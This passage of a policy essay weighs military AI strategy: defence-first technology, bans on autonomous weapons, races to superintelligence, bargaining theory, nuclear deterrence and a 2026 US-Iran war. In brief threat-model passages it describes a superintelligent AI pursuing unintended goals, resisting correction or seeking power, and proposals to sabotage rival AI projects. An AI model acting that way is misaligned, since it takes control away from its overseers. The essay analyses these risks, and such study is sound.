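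The same test helps decide what to share. A vaccine or a secure operating system protects Americans even if their rivals have it too. Balvi, a biological defence fund that Buterin supports, requires its projects to be open source. Publishing the software for interceptors, however, could show an attacker how to get past them. The United States could still supply interceptors to countries under threat.

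Governments face a similar choice over software flaws. Buterin thinks defenders can win in the long run by fixing the flaws, though he describes a common view that governments should stockpile undisclosed ones to deter cyberattacks.

### What a lead would then be worth

A simple model shows how better defences would change the value of dominance. Let *k* be the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of defending against it. If an attacker spends *A* and a defender spends *D*, the attack succeeds when *A* is greater than *k* × *D*.

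If *k* is one third, a country is safe only if it spends at least three times as much on defence as its rival spends on attack. Two equally rich countries cannot both be safe, so each has a strong reason to seek dominance. If *k* is 3, each is safe unless its rival spends more than three times as much.

The model leaves out allies, geography and nuclear weapons. But it suggests that in a world where defence has the advantage, the United States could be safe without a lead and would lose less if China overtook it. The United States would also gain less from being ahead, because its rivals would be harder to defeat.

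Putting defence first has a serious drawback, which Buterin doesn't discuss in these essays. Strong defences protect whoever holds the ground, including an army that has just seized it. If defending had been much easier than attacking in 1991, Iraq might have kept Kuwait. The United States would also find it harder to stop a massacre in another country.

For this reason, d/acc would work best if small states had strong defences before an attack. The United States would do better to help Taiwan resist an invasion than to plan on liberating it afterwards. Until such defences exist, the United States needs other ways to deter attacks on itself and its allies.

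### Does AI favour attack by its nature?

The computer scientist Wei Dai liked Buterin's approach but worried that AI may favour attack. Rob Wiblin put Dai's argument to Buterin in an interview for 80,000 Hours. AI will probably speed up research in many fields at once, he said, and a devastating weapon with no good defence from just one of them may be enough to destabilise the world or even cause human extinction. Dai's objection resembles Buterin's own objection to American dominance, which is that it relies on everything going right.

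Buterin replied that strong defences in one area can make up for weak ones in another. Although cannon made castles much less useful, he was not sure that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He was more worried about the transition, when new weapons might arrive before the defences against them, and accepted that some fields of research might have to slow down.

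His reply works better for conquest than for destruction. To conquer a country, an army has to find targets, move troops, supply them and hold territory, and the defender may be able to stop it at any of these stages. Someone who only wants to kill people may need just one method that works. For example, secure computers do little to stop a biological virus that is already spreading.

Dai also gave the example of manipulation, arguing that training an AI to manipulate people is straightforward, while training one to protect them from manipulation seems much harder. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin proposes giving people their own AI assistants, so that a superhuman persuader would face a person helped by an AI only slightly less capable. But the assistant would have to recognise manipulation, which is the part Dai considers difficult.

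Buterin replies in most detail to a scenario in which an AI tries to kill everyone with engineered diseases. He estimates that better air quality could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he puts the overall reduction at a factor of perhaps 10 to 20.

He thinks this would stop even measles from spreading. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, and an outbreak shrinks only if each person infects fewer than one other on average. An 18-fold reduction would just about achieve this, but a tenfold reduction would not. The estimate also assumes that the three measures work independently and that people adopt them widely.

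Buterin argues that even imperfect defences might deter an already powerful attacker, because it would risk losing its power if the plan partly failed. This would not work if the attacker already controlled every local security force, could hack them all at once, or could persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. He worries that governments could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir".

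### Is there enough time?

Buterin's critics in AI safety also told him that his plan might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but not if it were about six years away. In *d/acc* he calls this the most compelling argument against his first essay.

He also wants to buy time. He would first make people who build, sell or use AI legally liable for the harm it causes, though he admits this would not solve the problem of militaries. If that were not enough, he would use the chip lock to slow AI down. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a century of complacent work.

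He also argues that defenders would have advanced AI. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

This depends on the second-strongest AI staying close behind, and Buterin himself had doubted that it would. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that if all AIs improved at the same exponential rate, the ratio between the leader and the others would stay the same, but if growth were faster than exponential, even a small lead could widen. The leader might then become unstoppable before anyone had installed the filters.

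Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a scenario of his own, including a page on defensive technologies that people could start working on today. That page could include spare transformers for the power grid, shelters for aircraft and guns that shoot down cheap drones. None of these requires superintelligence, and a government could order them now. Secure software for every weapon and an independent power supply for every village would take much longer.

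## The case for restraint and mutual limits

Good defences will take years to build, and many critics of military AI want to limit its weapons in the meantime. Some would ban weapons that choose human targets. Others mainly object to racing China to superintelligence. A third group accepts most military AI but would ban particular uses. These positions rest on different arguments, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

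### Machines that choose whom to kill

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. Its objection starts with the fact that the person who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. That person gives the weapon a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, and it strikes whatever its sensors match to that profile.

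The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that people cannot delegate these judgements to machines. A commander would therefore have to assess in advance every strike that an autonomous weapon might carry out while active. This is feasible for a gun defending a warship against missiles at sea, but much harder for a drone searching a town for fighters, because a fighter may surrender just before the strike and so gain legal protection.

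The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on where, when and against what they operate. Many of the interceptors that Buterin counts as defensive would remain legal because they shoot at missiles. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign by 270 organisations, welcomed both proposed bans in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*.

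Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds the moral argument that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes and reduces its victim to data, which campaigners call "digital dehumanization". There may also be nobody to hold responsible, because a court could hardly convict an operator for something a machine did unpredictably, and victims would struggle to sue the programmers.

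The legal argument could weaken as the technology improves. Paul Scharre, a former soldier and Pentagon analyst, told the Carnegie Council that AI could probably learn to distinguish a rifle from a rake better than people can. It is harder to judge whether the person holding the rifle is a lawful target, because that depends on what else is happening. Scharre thinks armies can use autonomous weapons lawfully, but doubts that all of them will want to.

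The argument from dignity would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, so improvements in accuracy wouldn't weaken it. But if autonomous drones killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths. Artillery crews often can't see the people they kill either, so if dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much ordinary bombardment violates it too. Human Rights Watch replies that people can choose to respect others' rights and can face punishment when they don't, while machines can do neither.

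The problem of responsibility looks easier to solve. A law could hold commanders responsible for activating a weapon whose behaviour they could not predict, although prosecutors might struggle to prove what a commander knew.

The proposed ban also leaves out a lot of military AI. The ICRC's paper sets aside decision-support systems, so the ban would not affect Maven, even if an officer had only seconds to approve each strike. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes a broader view and also discusses Israel's use of automated tools.

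### When machines replace soldiers

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons would be dangerous even if they did not increase civilian deaths, because they make it politically easier to wage war.

If machines replaced many of its soldiers, a government could invade a much weaker country with little opposition at home. The weaker side, unable to kill many of the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Two equally strong countries might be more willing to start small clashes between machines, which could grow into a larger war. Fewer people at the front would also mean fewer witnesses to war crimes. These risks grow as the technology improves, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

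The mechanism is plausible, but the paper does not measure its strength. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite very heavy losses, so soldiers' deaths do not restrain every government. They probably restrain a government more when voters can remove it. If so, autonomous weapons would weaken a check on war that matters most in democracies, which counts against the claim that democracies are the safest holders of military AI.

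Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prefer that nobody had developed these weapons, but they think the time for a full ban has largely passed. They would instead forbid countries from sending autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them. This would keep war politically difficult by keeping some soldiers in danger, but few governments would want to defend that reasoning to the soldiers' families.

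### The triple risk of racing

Unlike these arguments, the case against racing depends on the prospect of superintelligence, or AI that is smarter than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if the United States races to build it, the country could be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even the winner would probably need a large lead to dominate others, and that rivals could steal its models. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop the most capable state spies. The money the United States spends on racing could therefore also advance China's AI.

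The risk of war comes partly from uncertainty. States can count each other's missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, so both sides might expect to win. A country that feared falling hopelessly behind might also start a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and either country might take a similar risk if its rival were visibly about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between them.

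The country that wins a race to build superintelligent AI could still lose control of it. The AI might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist attempts to correct it. Racing leaves less time to prevent this, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety. Officials might accept a substantial chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was losing to China.

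Experts disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey result is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because an AI that seeks power may not get it.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety assumes that China would not attack first. It also assumes that the American government cares about safety, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in it. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power inside the United States. Aschenbrenner could reply that if China is going to race anyway, it would still be better for a cautious United States to lead than a reckless China.

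### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Its public statements and behaviour do not suggest such a race, and AI research lacks the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the story. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

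This evidence counts against an open Chinese race, but a secret one could easily go undetected. Some of the earlier evidence against a race is also weaker now. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited low government investment in the most advanced AI as a sign that no race was under way, but the Pentagon's latest request for AI computing infrastructure makes that harder to argue.

The evidence also does not show that China is holding back on military AI in general, which its policy of "intelligentization" promotes. An American admiral could accept everything Rendall and colleagues say about superintelligence and still want more drones to defend Taiwan.

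### Why each side might race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the reasoning behind a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. They then lower the payoff when both countries race to account for the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to account for the possibility that a lead might not bring dominance.

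| Outcome | Value to your country, according to supporters of racing | Revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only your country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Restraint is not yet the better choice under the revised numbers. If the rival races, racing is still better than holding back (1 against 0), and if the rival holds back, the two choices are equal (3 each).

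The argument therefore works only if American restraint makes China less likely to race. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China races if the United States does. On the revised numbers, racing is worth 1.2 on average, and restraint is worth more only if it cuts the chance that China races to below 60%. These figures are only an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to rank the outcomes, not to give their exact values.

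Restraint could also be right if human extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance. A race between the two countries might then be worse than China racing alone, in which case the United States should hold back even if China did not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their payoffs, and they take no position on what to do about a rival certain to race.

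Some advocates of restraint hope that inspections and penalties could enforce an agreement. They are unsure about a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former chair of NSCAI) and Alexandr Wang, under which states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. A missile strike on a data centre, they worry, could start the war that restraint is supposed to prevent.

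Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on keeping AI under control, a step that requires less trust. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not launch a missile, and they would also be safer if China did not lose control of a superintelligent AI.

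### Limits on particular uses

Scharre thinks a rule of "no AI or no autonomy" is impractical because the technology is widely available. He is more worried about the safety of the most capable AI models than about autonomous weapons, and believes governments could control those models through the chips used to build them. Developers use tens of thousands of advanced chips to build each model, and only a few countries can make the chips or the equipment for producing them.

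Controls on chips would do little to limit drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the computer on one drone capable of autonomous swarming performs 100 trillion operations per second, while American export limits in 2023 started at 4,800 trillion. A treaty against drones that hunt people would not slow the construction of data centres, so governments that worry about both dangers need separate policies.

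In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues propose limits on specific uses of military AI. They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight. They would also ban "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers, partly because people tend to trust fluent machines too much.

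Other AI weapons would have to meet shared testing standards, because a system that learned to recognise vehicles in forests, for example, may misidentify them in a desert. Each government would do its own testing, so it would not have to reveal secrets. The standards would also apply to AI that advises people on the use of lethal force, so, unlike the ICRC's ban, they would cover Maven.

Some proposals in this group are voluntary. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2020 proposal by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and colleagues for "confidence-building measures". Countries would be more open with each other about their military AI without agreeing to reduce it. This could reassure a rival that overestimates American weapons, but it might alarm one that underestimates them.

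Even binding limits may not hold in wartime. Scharre points out that many people condemned unrestricted submarine warfare after the First World War, yet the United States adopted it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### If rivals do not hold back

The main objection to all these proposals is the one that NSCAI raised against a ban: one-sided restraint rewards the less scrupulous.

Supporters of a ban can answer that some acts are wrong even if the enemy commits them. This position is consistent, but an army that refused to let drones target soldiers autonomously could be at a serious disadvantage. Drones already cause most Russian casualties in Ukraine, and radio jamming gives both sides a reason to make them autonomous.

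Campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons that binds every country. Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries in favour, but the Kroc Institute notes that a small group of powerful countries, including the United States, opposes even discussing one. Most of these opponents have invested heavily in autonomous weapons, so their participation matters most.

Opponents of racing answer that China has not irrevocably chosen to race, and that a superintelligent AI outside human control would threaten China too. That gives China a selfish reason to hold back, but only if its leaders believe the danger is real.

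Some limits on particular uses are worth keeping even if nobody else does. The United States gains little by letting software launch its nuclear missiles, and it benefits from testing its weapons properly whatever Russia does. But these limits take away nothing an army badly wants. A government will be much less willing to give up a weapon that could help it win unless it can check that its rivals have given it up too.

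## Does technological dominance keep the peace?

Many supporters of American leadership would rather not depend on rivals' restraint, and expect a large enough lead to keep the peace by itself. Political scientists have debated this idea for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### One dominant power

William Wohlforth made the case for dominance in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). In a unipolar world, one great power is far stronger than all the others. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and the United States led in both military and economic strength. Wohlforth argued that no other country could hope to overtake it soon, so the great powers had stopped the competition for first place that had caused many of their worst wars. Any country that tried to catch up would also alarm its neighbours, who would resist it long before it could threaten America.

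Some statistics support him. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) compared pairs of countries between 1816 and 1965 and found that war was less likely when one was overwhelmingly stronger. But in some of these pairs the weaker country may have given in. In March 1939 Germany occupied the Czech lands without a war because the Czechoslovak government told its army not to resist.

Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011), by contrast, argues that American dominance led to frequent war. He calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. The first two decades of American dominance made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war. Monteiro argues that this happened because no other great power remained to restrain the United States or protect weaker countries from it. A weak country that defied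 Washington had to protect itself, ideally with nuclear weapons, which gave Washington a reason to attack before that country got them.

Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because Wohlforth is mainly concerned with wars between great powers and Monteiro with wars against weak ones. Monteiro also counts years at war rather than deaths. About 95,000 American troops died in Korea and Vietnam, when the Soviet Union was a strong rival, compared with roughly 7,000 in the later wars in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan. A dominant America may therefore fight more often but lose fewer troops. Its dominance could save lives overall if it also prevented a war with China.

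Research on power transitions suggests that the risk of war comes from changes in the balance of power. A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the declining leader is more likely to start the war, while it can still win. They disagree about who attacks, but both give reasons to prefer a steady balance to a quickly changing one. AI could change the balance much faster than industrialisation or population growth did.

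### The commitment problem

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing to a settlement that reflects who would probably win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

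Suppose countries A and B both want a territory that is worth 1 now and 3 later, or 4 in total. A war would reduce each country's total by 0.1, and the winner would keep the territory for good. A has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 1.9 to A (half of 4, minus 0.1).

If A waits, the best it can hope for today is that B lets it have the whole territory for now, which is worth 1. But suppose A knows that its chance of winning will fall to 20%. Fighting later would then be worth only 20% of 3, minus 0.1, which is 0.5. B would have no need to offer more than that, so waiting gives A at most 1.5. A does better by fighting now. (Even if A bargained brilliantly later, B would rather fight than give up more than 0.7, so A's total could not exceed 1.7.)

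B would like to prevent this war. It could promise A a share worth 1 later, which would give each country 2 in total instead of the 1.9 that each expects from fighting. But once B is stronger, it can offer A only 0.5 and keep 2.5 for itself. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

Now suppose A's chance of winning will fall only to 40%. Fighting later would be worth 1.1, so waiting can give A 2.1 and A has no reason to attack. With these numbers, A breaks even when its future chance of winning is one third.

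The war happens because A expects a large loss of power, even if neither country is aggressive or irrational. An American lead that grew slowly would therefore be less dangerous than the one Aschenbrenner imagines, in which superintelligence puts the United States decades ahead within a few years. In his scenario, China would face much the same choice as A.

A's choice also depends on the cost of war. If war cost each country more than 1 instead of 0.1, fighting today would be worth less than 1 to A. A would then do better to keep the territory for now, even if it expected to lose everything later. This is why a country has much less reason to attack a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, even when the balance of power is changing quickly.

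Countries could also avoid the problem if they found a way to make their promises binding. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a processor that could prove what a chip had done and limit what it could do. If B could show A that its AI chips would never run certain military programs, A would have less to fear. But both countries would first have to trust the processor, and each would suspect the other of hiding a way around it.

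### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. If a technological lead lets a country keep the peace on its own terms, these years should show it.

The great powers did not fight each other, but the Soviet Union did not do what the United States wanted. It tightened its control over Eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States flew in food and coal. Stalin also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and hurried to build his own bomb.

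The American nuclear monopoly may still have made Stalin more cautious. In early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. The timing fits this explanation, but the communists had also just won the civil war in China, and American combat troops had left South Korea. Historians cannot easily tell how much the Soviet bomb influenced his decision.

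The commitment problem seems to predict that the United States would have attacked before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Some Americans did favour a preventive war, but President Truman refused, for both moral and practical reasons. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. American intelligence also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test.

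A country can be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still not be dominant. The same could be true of the first country to build superintelligence, if it had only a few data centres and had not yet turned the AI's ideas into weapons.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States had a far larger advantage over Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. On 28 February 2026 the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, and the opening strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei.

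Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave two rather different reasons for the timing of the US attack on Iran. On 2 March he said the United States attacked when it did because it knew that its ally Israel was about to strike and feared that Iran would retaliate against American forces, according to Agence France-Presse's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026).

He also argued that time was running out. In a US government editorial published by VOA, he said that Iran was building over 100 missiles a month, while only six or seven interceptors could be built in that time. He warned that in a year or a year and a half Iran might have enough missiles and drones to protect its nuclear programme from any attack. According to The Cipher Brief, he later told a Senate committee that this was "a risk that we were running out of time to address".

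That is very close to the commitment problem, except that the country worried about losing its advantage was much stronger than its rival. Rubio feared that the United States would no longer be able to attack Iran without unacceptable losses. He did not claim that Iran would soon be able to conquer the United States. A dominant country may therefore fight to preserve its dominance, even against a rival that could never take its place.

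But Rubio's argument does not prove why the war began. President Trump also cited Iran's killing of protesters and its decades of violence abroad, according to Michigan Public (2026). Governments often give several reasons for a war, and their public reasons may not be the ones that mattered most.

American forces won most of the battles. By 6 April they had damaged or sunk 155 Iranian vessels, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026), whose headline gave a death toll in the thousands. A ceasefire followed, but some strikes resumed within weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*.

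The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war. Heavier fighting broke out again in July, and an Iranian attack on a base in Jordan killed three American soldiers. By 26 July the Pentagon had counted 18 Americans dead and 624 wounded, according to The New York Times' *US-Iran war enters sixth month and a period of greater uncertainty*. On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and was still claiming attacks on ships there.

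The war has also used up weapons that the United States might need elsewhere. The Pentagon's inspector general put the war's cost up to 30 June at $33.4 billion. Two thirds of that went on munitions, and the inspector general confirmed a shortfall, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). Stewart's *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (2026) reported that the cost had passed $47 billion by late October. Missiles fired at Iran can no longer help to deter China, so using military superiority against a weak opponent may leave a country less able to deter a strong one.

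Supporters of American leadership can reply that Iran did not start this war, so deterrence did not fail in the usual sense, and that superior technology kept American deaths low. Both points are fair, but the war counts against the idea that a weaker side gives way once it sees that it cannot win. Iran only had to survive and make the war expensive. The case fits Monteiro's theory better than a simple belief in peace through strength, although one war cannot show how often dominance leads to fighting.

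In a chapter for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon notes that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its huge military advantage, the United States has not been able to make North Korea give them up. A government that considers this example could reasonably conclude that it needs nuclear weapons too.

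### Could AI expose hidden nuclear weapons?

A nuclear deterrent depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their missiles in submarines and on trucks. An attacker today does not know where all of them are, and its own missiles are not fast and precise enough to destroy every fixed silo before the defender launches, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*.

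AI could make hiding harder by combining faint clues from satellites, sonar and radio signals. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing technology improve ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 it has made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. In this scenario, before the last of them first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the submarines' lives.

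Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could make a disarming attack reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, in an operation that nobody could rehearse at full scale.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a country has 50 hidden launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 61% chance of destroying them all. In the other 39% of cases, at least one launcher survives, and it might destroy a city.

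In reality the chances would not be independent, because one cyberattack on a command system might stop every launcher from firing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers such a "wonder weapon", which could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control. Fearon answers that countries can disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. He also argues that disabling communications would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

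The defender could also make itself harder to disarm. It could build decoys and route its trucks using random numbers, which even a superintelligent AI could not predict. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships. A government could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in peacetime, which would also get around any missile shield.

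Some of these countermeasures are themselves frightening. They also take time, and Fearon's argument is weakest if the advantage from AI grows from modest to decisive before the defender can respond. Decoys and random routes might be ready quickly, but a new class of submarine would not. Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at judging how a superintelligence could disarm them than gorillas are at judging how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but not a reason to expect the opposite.

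A government that fears AI has made its weapons vulnerable may also launch them early in a crisis to avoid losing them, even if the fear is unfounded. Fearon accepts that this kind of mutual fear is a more likely danger than a planned surprise attack.

If he is right about second-strike capability, an AI lead would be worth less against China than many supporters hope. Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win, even if its army is weaker. In a war over Taiwan, better American drones might stop Chinese ships, but China would still care just as much about the island.

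An article in Lawfare argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AI undermines deterrence, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, putting everyone in danger, whoever is ahead.

The dilemma is a strong argument against seeking a lead big enough to disarm China, but a smaller lead could still be useful. Fearon expects AI to help armies fight opponents without nuclear weapons, and to help them take or defend places that neither nuclear power considers vital. So a modest lead could deter a limited attack without threatening the rival's survival.

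### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope the threat of sabotage would discourage countries from racing to build superintelligence. In their 2025 proposal, a leading country's rivals might start with spies and corrupt insiders, move on to cyberattacks that ruin its AI's training, and finally bomb its data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing.

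They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. To stop sabotage from growing into a general war, they propose that governments make clear in advance how they might respond, and build data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing is different. A nuclear power can wait until bombs have fallen and then retaliate, so it doesn't need to guess whether an attack is coming. A rival that wants to stop a superintelligence project has to sabotage it before it succeeds. If the rival acts too early, it may start a war over an AI that would never have worked, and if it waits too long, the AI may already be able to stop the sabotage.

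Saboteurs would also have trouble knowing what to destroy. A company can keep copies of a model in several places, and its researchers would remember their ideas after losing a data centre. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably would not work. The remaining option is to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country, and few leaders would do that to stop what might look like harmless research.

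The commitment problem helps show when the proposal could work. If a little sabotage slowed the leading country enough that its rival's future chance of winning fell only to 40%, rather than to 20%, the rival would no longer have a reason to go to war. But the leader would have to accept the sabotage without retaliating. States often tolerate spying and minor cyberattacks, but they might not tolerate losing a project they believed their survival depended on.

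The United States would be an obvious target. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller describes it as the leader in the most advanced AI and argues that it will want to deter attacks on its AI companies. He thinks what governments believe about the race matters more for deterrence than how close anyone really is to winning. So politicians who describe AI as a race for control of the world may be giving rivals a reason to attack.

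Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends pursuing the same aim through mutual restraint, assurances to rivals and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This approach would be less likely to start a war by accident, but it would also do less to stop a government that had already decided to race.

### How long would a lead last?

A lead deters rivals only while it lasts, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Soviet spies in the bomb project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, shortened it, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American design. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could use what it had stolen. A spy who stole an advanced AI model would have a finished product that could run on any large enough set of suitable chips.

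Mueller suggests that China could be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then learning from their results. It may not need to steal anything or attack anyone. Knowing that a method works spares the follower many failed experiments.

A country that leads in AI models also has to turn that lead into weapons. Fearon points out that if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, organise production and train soldiers to use it. Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast, telling Pruet and colleagues that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Black (2026) likewise argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that organisation, culture and military doctrine will help determine how far AI changes the balance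 of power.

If the United States needs three years to turn a new model into useful weapons, and China needs one year to match the model, American forces may never benefit fully from having it first. They could still stay ahead by adopting AI faster than China. Automated research and production could shorten the time both countries need to turn a model into weapons.

A short lead would disappoint supporters of dominance but could make war less likely. China would have little reason to risk a war over an American advantage it expected to copy within a year. Measures to make the lead last, such as better protection against spies and tighter controls on chips, would frighten China more and give it more reason to act before the lead became permanent. The United States still has good reasons to protect its models, since terrorists and other governments could steal them too.

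## Can weapons be sorted into offensive and defensive?

The d/acc approach is to build defences instead of seeking a technological lead, which may be hard to keep and dangerous to pursue. A government can favour defence only if it can tell which weapons are defensive and if "defence has the advantage" has a definite meaning. Political scientists have argued about both points since the 1970s.

### Jervis's four cases

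In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when a country can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. He argued that this depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other countries can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
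|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful countries arm for attack, and may strike first | Countries still alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | Peaceful countries can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may pay | "Doubly stable": peaceful countries need no offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy |

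Jervis thought most of history came closest to the top right-hand box. Fortifications and obstacles usually made attacking harder than defending, but the armies that supported the forts could also march on a neighbour.

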